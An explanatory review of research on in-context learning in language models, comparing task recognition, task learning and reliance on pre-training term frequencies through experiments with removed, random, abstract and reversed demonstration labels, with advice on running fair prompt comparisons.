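# In-context learning in language models: task recognition and the influence of pre-training term frequencies

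## Few-shot prompting and the competing explanations of it

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to carry out a task from examples or instructions in its input, with no change to the model. For example, someone who wants to sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable can paste in a few sorted reviews, add an unsorted one, and have the model classify it. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) named this ability in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, and researchers have disagreed ever since about what the examples do. Some think the model uses them to identify which already learned task to perform, while others think it learns something new from them. Researchers have also found that accuracy on a question correlates with how often its words and numbers occurred in the training text, which has led some to doubt that the model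 has learned the task in any general form.

### How a prompt works

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. The software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (in GPT-3, a token averaged about 0.7 of a word). Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and the model predicts again. The predictions depend on the model's weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them.

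Pre-training is the long first phase of that training. The model processes a very large body of text, the pre-training data, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. A model that has only been pre-trained is called a base model. The original GPT-3 was a base model, as were most of the models in early experiments on in-context learning. The assistants people use today have been trained further to follow instructions.

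A prompt is the text that the model has to continue. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction or a question, such as "What is 23 times 18?", which the model should continue with 414. A one-shot prompt puts one solved case, called a demonstration, before the question, such as "What is 24 times 42?" with the answer 1008. A few-shot prompt has several demonstrations, and a prompt with k of them is called a k-shot prompt. Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 demonstrations, because GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, whereas fine-tuning, the older method, changes them by training on thousands of examples of one task.

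GPT-3 gave the exact product on 19.8% of 2,000 random problems of this kind zero-shot, 27.4% with one demonstration and 29.2% with fifty. For two-digit addition, the figures were 76.9%, 99.6% and 100%. These results are outdated by present standards, but the early arguments about in-context learning were largely about numbers like them.

Definitions of in-context learning vary. Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues (2024), in *The Prompt Report*, a survey of prompting methods, point out that the GPT-3 paper seems to contain two, one that includes instructions and one limited to demonstrations. They adopt the broader one. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) goes further and groups few-shot prompting with instruction following and role playing, arguing that any nontrivial dependence of later text on earlier text produces some in-context learning. The broad sense is more useful here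 because it lets an experimenter remove the demonstrations, keep an instruction, and still be studying the same ability.

### Recognising a task or learning one

Brown and colleagues used "few-shot learners" in their title and called the ability "meta-learning", which suggests that the model has learned how to learn. But they explained in a footnote that they meant their terms to stay neutral on whether the model learns a new task from scratch at inference (while it runs on the prompt) or recognises a pattern from its training. They conceded in their list of limitations that they did not know which of these happens.

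Brown and colleagues instead described a spectrum of possibilities. At one end, the training data contains demonstrations like those in the prompt, and the model only has to continue in the same way. Further along, the task is familiar but its format is new, and further still, the model adapts to a particular style of a general task such as question answering. At the far end, it learns a skill entirely from the prompt. Brown and colleagues thought that GPT-3's place on the spectrum might vary by task. They wrote that translation must be learned in pre-training, though possibly from text organised very differently from the test. Unscrambling words and using nonsense words seemed to them the tasks most likely to be learned from the prompt. In one trial, they defined "farduddle" as jumping up and down really fast, and GPT-3 produced a sentence about a little sister who got excited and "started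 doing these crazy farduddles".

These placements were judgements of plausibility, not measurements. Brown and colleagues thought their scrambled words were unlikely to occur in the training data, but said they could not be certain. The "farduddle" trial uses a new word, but the task is familiar because dictionaries often define a term and then use it in a sentence. The trial could therefore reasonably be classed as recognition.

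Schulhoff and colleagues call the word "learn" in "in-context learning" misleading, because a prompt may only specify a skill that the training data already covered. They note that practitioners often use the term for cases where the model seems to pick up something new.

### Why arithmetic is a poor test

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020) raised a still useful objection about the arithmetic tests in *GPT-3*, a post from late May, just after the paper appeared.

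In this argument, nostalgebraist concedes that GPT-3 is not just looking up memorised sums. Brown and colleagues had some evidence for this, since they searched the training data for their three-digit problems and found only 17 of 2,000 additions and 2 of 2,000 subtractions. Many of the model's wrong answers also looked like failures to carry a one. So the model is working the problems out somehow, and nostalgebraist sees two ways it could do so, probably in some mixture. Pre-training may have given it a working grasp of ordinary arithmetic, from all the related numbers in the text. Or it may have a general capacity to pick up any formal system from examples, including "fake arithmetics" in which the plus sign means something else.

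If the model can do only ordinary arithmetic, the demonstrations add no useful information, because there is no other meaning of "plus" to rule out. If it has a general capacity to work with a great many systems, the demonstrations matter because they specify which one to use. But that capacity would be astonishing in a language model, and nostalgebraist doubted that Brown and colleagues meant to claim that the model has it.

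The blogger's best guess was that they had split the job into knowing how to do arithmetic, which comes from training, and knowing that the current text requires it, which comes from the prompt. Even then, fifty demonstrations are far too many, because the fiftieth could rule out only a perverse system that agrees with addition 98% of the time. Arithmetic is therefore a bad task for studying learning from examples.

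GPT-3's scores fit this well. On addition problems, one demonstration raised accuracy by almost 23 points, and forty-nine more raised it by 0.4 points. Accuracy had hardly any room left to improve by then, so multiplication is the better test. Accuracy on multiplication was 27.4% after one demonstration, and forty-nine more added 1.8 points, which is not far from sampling noise on 2,000 questions.

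In the LessWrong discussion of *gpt 3 a disappointing paper*, one commenter argued that the jump from zero-shot to few-shot arithmetic all but proves the general capacity, since the weights do not change and the improvement must therefore happen while the model reads the prompt. The premise is right, but the conclusion does not follow, because a demonstration can improve accuracy without teaching any arithmetic. It can show what sort of text the question belongs to and what form the answer should take, which a bare question leaves open. In the same discussion, nostalgebraist proposed a more decisive test, which compares the model's accuracy on ordinary arithmetic with its accuracy on fake arithmetics. Another commenter sketched a version with a made-up operation, written "@", and a handful of solved cases.

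The claim that extra demonstrations should add nothing is probably too strong. The same blogger, writing as nost (2021), observed in *larger language models may disappoint you* that a base model learns to continue human text, mistakes included, so much of its job is to predict the errors a given author would make. A sum is more likely to be correct if it follows forty-nine correct sums than if it follows one. On this view, later demonstrations could raise accuracy by marking the text as the work of someone careful. That would still be recognition, in this case of the source's reliability, so the case against using arithmetic as a test of learning still holds.

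### Which task, and how well

That 2021 post also draws a distinction that most of the later evidence addresses. A few-shot score, nost wrote, depends both on whether the model can guess what the prompt's author wants and on whether it can do it. People tend to read the score as a measure of ability alone, so when a larger model scores higher, they conclude that it is better at the task, though it may only be better at guessing which task the author had in mind.

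Multiplication shows that a model can identify a task and still perform it badly. GPT-3 got seven in ten products wrong even after seeing fifty solved examples, which should have made the task clear. Failure to identify the task is a poor explanation for so many errors. The type of error also helps show whether the model identified the task. A model that answers "What is 24 times 42?" with 66 has added the numbers and may have misidentified the task. One that answers 1018, close to the correct 1008, has most likely identified the task but made a mistake in the calculation.

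Task recognition and task learning are both accounts of what the demonstrations do. In task recognition, the demonstrations identify a task that the model learned in pre-training, and the model then applies what it learned. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) took this view in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, where they described the main function of examples as "task location". In task learning, the model uses the demonstrations to learn a mapping from inputs to answers that it did not learn in pre-training.

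Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, turned the contrast into something one can test. Their case is classification, where each answer is one of a few labels and the label mapping is the rule that pairs inputs with labels: praise with "positive", complaint with "negative". Write the demonstrations as pairs (x₁, y₁) to (xₖ, yₖ), and the new input as x. If the model relies on task recognition alone, the probability it gives to an answer y satisfies

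p(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ}).

On the left side of the equation, the model has the demonstrations as pairs. On the right, it has the same inputs and labels, but no information about which label belongs to which input. The equation means that the pairing makes no difference. For example, a string of film reviews, each followed by "The sentiment is" and then "positive" or "negative", is recognisable as sentiment classification even if half the labels are wrong. The model can then label the new review using its prior, meaning what it favours as a result of pre-training before it reads any demonstration. If the labels are instead 0 and 1, and a coin toss decides which digit stands for praise, the prior doesn't help. The model can learn what the digits mean only from the pairing, and succeeding at this counts as task learning.

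The boundary between task recognition and task learning is less clear than the equation implies. For example, a prompt might show "24 # 42" with the answer 1008. Only the pairing of question and answer reveals that the symbol means multiplication, so this is task learning according to the equation. But the model is applying an operation it already had. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model that appears to learn a new mapping may be matching the pattern in the demonstrations to a concept from pre-training, which they would be willing to call an advanced form of task recognition.

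Later work has kept the distinction but made it less sharp. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete during pre-training, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis in which demonstrations retrieve pre-training tasks, similar tasks, or tasks composed from them, and a composed task falls between old and new. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) treats demonstrations as evidence about a hidden task and examines which components of that task the model recovers, which allows for partial identification.

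A different sort of explanation is that models rely on term frequency, which is how often a word or number, or a set of them close together, occurs in the pre-training data. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) found that models are more accurate on arithmetic questions whose terms are more frequent. They summarise the effect as a performance gap, which is accuracy on questions with the most frequent tenth of terms minus accuracy on questions with the least frequent tenth. They argue that a model with a sound grasp of multiplication should do about as well on 23 as on 24, however often each number appeared in training.

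A large accuracy gap between common and rare numbers is evidence about how well the model multiplies particular pairs of numbers, but much weaker evidence about what the demonstrations did. A model can clearly recognise from the prompt that the task is multiplication and still do worse on rare numbers, because it learned to multiply them less thoroughly during pre-training. So a frequency effect does not refute task recognition, but it does count against the stronger belief, often attached to task recognition, that the recognised task is a general procedure that works equally well for every input. Term frequency could also affect recognition itself, since demonstrations full of rare terms might be weaker evidence of what the task is.

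The table shows what each explanation predicts if it alone accounts for a model's behavior, which will rarely be the case. "Scrambled" means the experimenter assigns the labels at random.

| Explanation | Examples removed | Labels scrambled | Task new to the model | Terms rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task recognition | Little loss, if an instruction makes the task clear | Little loss, while the inputs and the set of labels stay familiar | Failure, or a switch to the nearest familiar task | No prediction: depends on how evenly pre-training taught the task |
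| Task learning | Large loss | Large loss, because the pairing no longer carries a rule | Success, improving with more demonstrations | Small gap, if the model picks up a general rule |
| Reliance on term frequency | No prediction about the average; common terms keep their advantage | No prediction about the average; common terms keep their advantage | Any success falls mostly on common terms | Lower accuracy, even when the task is plain |

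## Compare the prompt with and without examples

The simplest way to find out what demonstrations do is to remove them from the prompt and compare accuracy. If the model is just as accurate with only a description of the task, it could already do the task, and the demonstrations mainly served to identify it.

Reynolds and McDonell based their argument for "task location" on this comparison. Like Brown and colleagues, they believed that GPT-3 must have learned to translate in pre-training, because a few translated sentences contain so little vocabulary and grammar. They then tested whether the model could translate without these examples.

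### The French-to-English experiment

The test sentences came from WMT'14, a standard translation dataset, and the measure was BLEU. BLEU compares a machine translation with a human one. It takes the share of the machine's single words that also occur in the human version (p₁), then does the same for runs of two, three and four consecutive words (p₂ to p₄). The score is

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4),

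where B is a penalty that falls below 1 if the output is too short. A good translation in different words can score far below 100. An output that stays in French matches almost nothing, and enough of these will drag down the score for the whole dataset.

Reynolds and McDonell first reran the prompt format from the GPT-3 paper, then tried two of their own. The "simple colon" prompt puts "French:" and the sentence on one line and "English:" on the next. The "master translator" prompt gives a French phrase and continues with "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English". They used Babbage and Curie, two models that OpenAI offered to customers, which they assumed were the GPT-3 versions with 6.7 and 13 billion weights.

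| Prompt | Demonstrations | Babbage (6.7 billion?) | Curie (13 billion?) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 paper's format, OpenAI's scores | 0 | 15.5 | 22.4 |
| | 1 | 31.6 | 31.4 |
| | 64 | 36.4 | 38.3 |
| GPT-3 paper's format, rerun | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Master translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

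On Curie, adding ten demonstrations to the colon prompt raised its score by 0.1 points, from 33.3 to 33.4. With ten demonstrations in both prompts, switching from the GPT-3 paper's format to the colon format added 5.5 points to the rerun score of 27.9. The colon prompt with no demonstrations also beat the rerun 10-shot prompt, but those two prompts differ in both wording and demonstrations.

Such a bare prompt probably works because it resembles pre-training text. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) notes that web text contains incidental translations in the same layout, with a language name followed by a colon and a sentence, and that models learn to associate this layout with translating.

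The most surprising score in the table is the colon prompt's 27.6 with one demonstration, nearly six points lower than with none. Reynolds and McDonell looked at the outputs and attributed the drop to "semantic contamination", meaning that the model treated the example as an earlier part of the same text and its meaning as relevant to the next sentence. The model would be much less likely to read ten unrelated sentences that way, which would explain why the score recovers to 33.4. They didn't count how often contamination happened, so this remains a reasonable guess.

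They also noticed that in many failures of OpenAI's zero-shot prompt, GPT-3 had not attempted to translate. Instead, it wrote another French sentence, or a row of underscores as if for a student to fill in. If demonstrations only locate the task, removing these cases from the scores should bring the zero-shot and 64-shot results close together. This would have been a better test than the one they ran, but they left it to future work.

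### How much the experiment proves

Reynolds and McDonell tested only one language pair, for lack of time and money. They say they saw the same pattern in question answering but give no figures. The model sizes were inferred. More seriously, their rerun scored well below OpenAI's results, for example 24.1 against 31.4 with one demonstration on the larger model. They suggested that the service had changed or that OpenAI had used settings they didn't know about. Either way, the few-shot prompt they beat was weak, and none of their zero-shot prompts came near the 38.3 that OpenAI reported with 64 demonstrations, a test they couldn't repeat.

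The smaller model's results are also less favourable to zero-shot prompts. The zero-shot colon prompt scored 23.5, while the rerun 10-shot prompt scored 25.1. The zero-shot master translator prompt scored higher than both, at 26.5, but trying several zero-shot wordings and only one few-shot wording in the same style gives the best zero-shot score an advantage.

The experiment shows that examples can be unnecessary, but even a flawless version couldn't show that they never teach, because the model must already know how to translate French into English. To test that, you would want a language that pre-training barely covered, such as Komi-Yazva, a small Uralic language of Russia. *A Komi-Yazva--Russian Parallel Corpus and Evaluation Protocol* (2026) compared prompts with zero, four and eight demonstrations, chosen by searching for relevant sentence pairs. Nearly all the models improved most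 between zero and four, and the gains for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.20 held up across different splits of the data. The demonstrations could be supplying content here, because relevant sentence pairs may well contain words that the model needs and doesn't know.

### Instruction-tuned and reasoning models

As expected, a task description alone seems to be more effective with models trained to follow instructions than it was with GPT-3. In *FewMMBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that accept images as well as text, adding examples to the prompt gave instruction-tuned models marginal gains at best, while some base models gained more than ten points.

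In mathematics, part of the previously reported benefit of demonstrations came from a scoring error. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested instruction-tuned models on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school word problems, and on harder competition problems. Their prompts asked for step-by-step working with the final answer in a box. The usual scoring program for GSM8K ignored the box and took the last number in the output, so it marked some correct answers wrong. Eight demonstrations taught the models to finish in a form the program could score correctly. After Cheng and colleagues fixed the program, the stronger models did about as well or better without demonstrations. Older and weaker models, such as Llama 2 7B, still improved with them.

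In tests by Cheng and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same GSM8K score with eight demonstrations as with none, but the demonstrations changed the outcome on 183 questions. The model got 92 questions wrong only without demonstrations and 91 wrong only with them, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled. It got another 91 wrong both ways. These counts suggest that the demonstrations affected the model's answers, although Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models largely ignore them.

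Equal scores with and without demonstrations are evidence of task recognition only if the scores are good, because a tie can also mean that the model failed to learn from the demonstrations. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) had GPT-5 predict which of two research ideas would do better. With three demonstrations, accuracy went from 57.65% to 57.89% at low reasoning effort and from 61.10% to 60.41% at high effort. Small models fine-tuned on thousands of such pairs did better than GPT-5, so models can learn the task from examples, but GPT-5 didn't learn it from three.

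Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, often do worse with demonstrations. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1* that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" the performance of DeepSeek's reasoning model, and they recommend describing the problem and the output format instead. To test whether poor demonstrations were the cause, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, used high-quality worked solutions and picked the ones most similar to each question. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, a single demonstration still cut accuracy by roughly 6–16%, and three cut it by up to 35%.

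Their main explanation, which is close to semantic contamination, is that the model treats a similar question as the same question and copies steps from it. The example they print illustrates this poorly. The question is about numbers divisible by 22 that use each digit from 1 to 8 once, and they fault the model for concluding, correctly, that the digits in odd positions and the digits in even positions each sum to 18. Better evidence is that accuracy partly recovered when they let the model reason with the demonstration present, then removed the demonstration before the model gave its final answer.

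Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, found the opposite when they tested smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. On AIME 2024, the model with 32 billion weights scored 10.0% with no demonstrations, 56.7% with one and 43.3% with five. The prompt with no demonstrations contained only the word "Question", the problem and the word "Answer". A model a quarter of the size, whose prompt used conversational speaker labels instead, scored 36.7% with no demonstrations and 23.3% with five. It's hard to believe that the smaller model was more than three times as good at mathematics, so the bare prompt probably often failed to trigger the larger model's long reasoning, while one worked solution was enough to trigger it.

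### When examples still help

Sometimes the help is clearly in the format. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, had five models sort 200 news articles into four categories. Their measure was F1, which combines missed articles and false alarms into a score with a maximum of 1. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.525 to 0.865 after a single demonstration. One article from one category can hardly teach a model what all four categories mean, so it must mostly have shown what an answer looks like. (With eight demonstrations the score fell back to 0.553.)

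The format of demonstrations can do harm in the same way. In *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, adding three demonstrations lowered scores in mathematics and science but improved question answering and summarisation for most models. The mathematics and science demonstrations gave answers without working, and the models probably copied this and skipped the reasoning.

The content of demonstrations matters more when the right answer depends on a convention. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1*, Huang and Wang (2025) asked the model to give Amazon reviews one of five ratings, from "Strongly Negative" to "Strongly Positive". Its score rose from 76.8% with no demonstrations to 91.3% with thirty, although its developers generally advise against including them. The zero-shot prompt already listed the ratings and specified the output format, so format is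 unlikely to explain the whole gain. The demonstrations also give some indication of where "Positive" ends and "Strongly Positive" begins in a particular dataset, which no one could deduce otherwise.

Format is even less likely to explain the results of Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*. They assigned fruit names to the points of a hidden grid and gave the model a random walk across it, written as a list of fruits. A few pairs of fruits then showed a move of two steps to the right, which the model had to apply to a new fruit. Each demonstration was a whole puzzle with the fruits rearranged, so the model couldn't simply copy locations. Accuracy rose with more demonstrations in all three Qwen3 base models they tested most closely. The scoring compared only the probabilities of the candidate fruits,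 so a badly formatted answer was impossible. It is harder to tell whether the models learned a new skill or worked out which existing one to use.

If a person can state the convention, stating it may work better than giving examples of it. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) measured how well translations suited their audience and purpose. For a model with 12 billion parameters, explicit instructions improved the score by an average of 11.1 points, while relevant examples improved it by 2.9.

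### Running the comparison fairly

An experimenter should test several wordings, each with and without demonstrations. In Reynolds and McDonell's table, ten demonstrations add 9.2 points to the larger model's score in the GPT-3 paper's format but only 0.1 in the colon format. Someone who tested only one format could therefore reach a confident conclusion that depended on the wording. An experimenter who plans to report the best wording should choose it using questions separate from those used for the reported score.

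The two prompts should differ only in their demonstrations. In *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment*, Fox, Robles and colleagues (2026) added eight demonstrations to a prompt for classifying school mathematics tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 58% to 67%. But they also converted the accompanying guide to a different file format, which may have contributed to the improvement. With only twelve tasks in the test, the improvement amounted to one more task classified correctly.

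Both prompts should specify the same answer format, and someone should read a sample of the raw outputs. Dwivedi and Soni's first scoring program failed to parse 76% of Llama 3.3 70B's answers with five demonstrations, which gave an F1 of 0.256. A corrected program gave 0.785, still below the zero-shot 0.907. Some of the remaining loss may also be scoring error, because the corrected program takes the first category name it finds, so an answer that mentions "world markets" before choosing Business counts as World. To separate the effect of format from that of content, one can add a third prompt with demonstrations that keep the layout but blank out the content, as Cheng and colleagues did.

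The comparison needs several random draws of demonstrations. Huang and Wang used one random seed and found that DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 91.3% with thirty demonstrations to 82.6% with fifty. With only one draw at each size, we can't tell whether the drop came from the number of demonstrations or from the particular reviews chosen.

Both prompts should be tested on the same questions, because then only the questions where their results differ affect the comparison. McNemar's test is based on those questions. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht, 2026) uses the test to compare the best prompting methods on five of its six datasets. If, out of n questions, b are answered correctly only without demonstrations and c only with them, the gain is (c − b)/n, with a standard error of roughly √(b + c)/n when the gain is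 small. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, b is 91, c is 92 and n is 1,319. The gain is 0.1 percentage points, with a margin of about 2 points (two standard errors), so that experiment could easily have missed a real effect of one point.

Trivial changes to the prompt can also shift accuracy by as much as a small gain from adding examples. *Dating the Model* (2026) changed only the date in the hidden instructions that precede a user's question. Across nine models and three benchmarks, accuracy differed between the best and worst dates by an average of 2.52 points with no examples and 2.27 points with five.

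## Change the labels in the examples

Removing the demonstrations from a prompt removes the layout, the typical inputs, the set of possible answers, and the pairing of each input with its answer. Only the pairing can teach a model a new label mapping. To isolate the pairing's effect, researchers keep the demonstrations and change their labels.

### One prompt in four versions

An example prompt contains four short film reviews, each followed by a label, and then a new review, "A joy to watch", for the model to label. The table shows four ways of labelling the same reviews. In the random version, a coin toss decides each label. The abstract version uses "foo" for praise and "bar" for complaint, and the reversed version swaps "positive" and "negative".

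| Review | Correct | Random | Abstract | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Superb acting" | positive | negative | foo | negative |
| "Two hours I want back" | negative | negative | bar | positive |
| "Warm and funny" | positive | positive | foo | negative |
| "Dull throughout" | negative | positive | bar | positive |
| **"A joy to watch", by recognition alone** | positive | positive | a guess | positive |
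| **"A joy to watch", by learning alone** | positive | a guess | foo | negative |

The reversed version distinguishes recognition from learning most clearly, because the two lead to opposite answers. The scores depend on which answer the experimenter counts as right. Some experimenters still count "positive" as right for praise, so a model that follows the reversed labels perfectly scores 0%, and a model that ignores them keeps its usual score. Others count the reversed answer as right, so the first model scores 100% and the second scores 100% minus its usual score.

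Random labels are a less decisive test. A model that stays accurate with them must be relying on pre-training, but a drop in accuracy could mean either that the model was learning from the pairs or that the random labels just made the task harder to identify.

### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested random labels on a large scale. They used six language models, from GPT-2 Large (774 million weights) to GPT-3 (175 billion), and got answers from each in two ways, so they count 12 models. The direct method picks the label that is most probable after the input, while the channel method picks the label that makes the input most probable. They tested most of the models on 26 datasets, 16 for classification and 10 for multiple choice, with 16 demonstrations per prompt. Because of limited resources, they tested GPT-3 and one other large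 model on only six datasets.

Min and colleagues found that replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. When they made every label wrong, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, kept 97% of the gain from demonstrations in multiple choice but lost nearly 10 points in classification.

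Other changes generally reduce performance more. When Min and colleagues replaced the inputs with sentences from unrelated news articles, most of the set-ups they tested lost 3 to 16 points. When they replaced the labels with random English words, the direct method lost 5 to 16 points and the channel method at most 2. They also assigned these words at random, so no model could have inferred their meanings, and the loss comes from removing the real set of answers from the examples. Showing inputs without labels, or labels without inputs, was no better than showing no examples.

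Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing what the inputs look like, what answers are possible and how the two are laid out. They agree with Reynolds and McDonell that examples locate a task, but don't think this makes them unnecessary, since examples may be the clearest way to point to one. They acknowledge that whether this counts as learning depends partly on the definition. Their models didn't learn new tasks from the prompt if learning means picking up which inputs go with which labels, but did if it includes adapting to a format and a set of answers.

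Some of this insensitivity came from models that could barely do the task. Min and colleagues note that three of their models, when used with the direct method, did no better than guessing on many classification datasets. Random labels can't lower a model's performance much if it is already guessing. Some drops were also much larger than the average. With random labels, GPT-J lost nearly 14 points on sentences from financial news.

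Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, went after those exceptions. They took 17 classification datasets, varied the percentage s of demonstrations with correct labels, and fitted a straight line to the accuracy y:

y = β₀ + β₁s.

Yoo and colleagues call the slope β₁ sensitivity. It is the number of points of accuracy lost for each percentage point of labels made wrong, and it averaged about 0.31 in their own set-up. Random labels in a two-label task are wrong about half the time, so this slope implies a loss of roughly 15 points, several times what Min and colleagues found. Yoo and colleagues had made only modest changes to the earlier set-up. They reported accuracy instead of F1, handled the prompts slightly differently, and looked at datasets one by one.

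Their other measure compares the loss from random labels with the whole benefit of having demonstrations:

ratio = (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with no demonstrations).

For example, if a model scores 50% with no demonstrations, 80% with correct labels and 74% with random ones, the ratio is 6/30, or 0.2. This means that pairing inputs with their correct labels accounts for a fifth of the benefit of the demonstrations.

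The slopes for individual datasets ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815. On most datasets with slopes under 0.1, the model performed poorly even with correct labels, which supports the suspicion about guessing. A hate speech dataset was at the high end of the range, and GPT-J's accuracy on it differed by as much as 80 points between all-correct and all-wrong labels.

That last figure probably exaggerates how much the model learned from the pairs, because the dataset is lopsided. If most posts are harmless, reversing the labels makes "hate" the most common label in the prompt, and a model that favours the most common label will get most posts wrong without having learned any pairing. Yoo and colleagues checked this by using demonstrations with equal numbers of each label for their lopsided datasets. Sensitivity fell, but it still averaged 0.308 for GPT-J and 0.189 for the larger GPT-NeoX.

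Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested the most extreme imbalance by giving all eight demonstrations the same label. After eight items labelled "cat", the models had to label descriptions of dogs, such as "barks, fetches sticks". Accuracy on the dogs fell to 12% or less in all six base models, which had between 0.8 and 8 billion weights. Five of them scored only 51–70% with balanced labels, so the most convincing case is Qwen3-8B, which scored 86% with balanced labels, 42% when seven of the eight labels were "cat", and 0% when all eight were.

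Liu treats this as a failure of in-context learning, but the models may not have done anything unreasonable. Someone who saw eight questions in a row with the answer "cat" might well conclude that the answer is always "cat". The result shows how much the random-label finding depends on both labels being present. Sixteen labels chosen by coin toss all match about once in 33,000 tries, so Min and colleagues would almost never have seen this case.

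Liu also labelled the demonstrations with a mixture of five nonsense words. The models then put 42–67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". This is consistent with Min and colleagues' claim that the labels in a prompt show the model which answers are available, even when those labels make no sense.

Accuracy may also not be sensitive enough for this test. If the probability of the right label falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the model still gives the right answer, so its accuracy doesn't change. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) therefore measures the average log probability of the right label, which in this example drops from −0.11 to −0.51. The paper tests Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon models on nine tasks, with every number of demonstrations from zero to the most that fit in the model's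 context window.

By this measure, random labels nearly always hurt performance on tasks the model could do. Llama 2 70B, the most capable model tested, got worse on all nine tasks. On film reviews, its average fell by 0.51, so the typical probability of the right label shrank by about 40%.

Kossen and colleagues suggest why Min and colleagues saw so little damage from changed labels. Min and colleagues used 16 demonstrations, and the damage grows with more. They tested only one model with over 20 billion weights, and larger models react more strongly. They also did not measure probabilities, and on some tasks their models performed close to guessing. The original results are not wrong for these reasons, but they describe fairly weak models with short prompts.

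### Abstract labels

Pan and colleagues compared correct, random and abstract labels in one experiment. They define task recognition as making no use of how inputs are paired with labels, so they attribute above-chance accuracy with random labels to recognition. The abstract labels are digits, letters or symbols, and the prompt doesn't describe the task, so above-chance accuracy should come from learning. With correct labels, accuracy can come from both recognition and learning.

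They used 16 datasets, which covered sentiment, toxicity, topic or stance, and whether one sentence follows from or paraphrases another. The models came from three families: GPT-3 (350 million to 175 billion weights), and Meta's OPT (350 million to 66 billion) and LLaMA (7 to 65 billion). Pan and colleagues drew new demonstrations for every test question and averaged over three prompt wordings. GPT-3 answered 150 questions per dataset, because of the cost, and the other models 1,350. (They put the sizes of Babbage and Curie at 1.3 and 6.7 billion, well below what Reynolds and McDonell had assumed.)

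It is hard to choose a label with no meaning. Pan and colleagues found that models associate "0" with "negative", so a model that saw 0 for complaint and 1 for praise could do better than chance without learning anything from the pairs. They therefore assigned the digits afresh for each prompt. Yoo and colleagues, who ran a smaller test with replacement labels, left out "0" for a similar reason. They also found that random words made worse labels than letters or numbers, and suggested that words carry stray associations.

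| Labels | Larger models | More demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accuracy rises, and stays highest overall | Accuracy generally rises |
| Random | Roughly flat | Roughly flat |
| Abstract | Rises steeply | Rises in large models, hardly changes in small ones |

Even small models scored well above guessing with random labels. The smallest GPT-3 averaged about 10 points above guessing with eight demonstrations, and the smallest OPT about 5. With small models or few demonstrations, abstract labels mostly gave lower accuracy than random ones, but in the largest models with 32 demonstrations, they gave much higher accuracy. The largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 demonstrations to do as well with abstract labels as with correct ones, while LLaMA 65B remained slightly less accurate with abstract labels.

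This is good evidence that large models can learn a pairing from the prompt, since the abstract version gives no other clue to what a 0 or a 1 stands for. The flat line for random labels is harder to interpret. Pan and colleagues take it to mean that recognition doesn't improve much with size. But a model that learns from pairs can also learn from wrong ones, and Kossen and colleagues suggest that a capable model might detect that the answers in the examples are arbitrary and give arbitrary answers too. Recognition could therefore improve with size while random labels do more harm, and the two effects could cancel out.

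Pan and colleagues allow that learning from abstract labels may be an advanced form of task recognition. If so, a model that already distinguishes praise from complaint only has to find out that 1 means praise. This fits their finding that accuracy with abstract labels rose more steeply in sentiment classification than in the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. If models were learning the whole task from 32 examples, their prior ability would matter less, though an easier task is also easier to learn from scratch.

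Wei, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, got similar results when they replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar". Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones, and size mattered most on the hardest tasks. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM scored close to chance with 8 billion and 62 billion weights, and well above chance with 540 billion.

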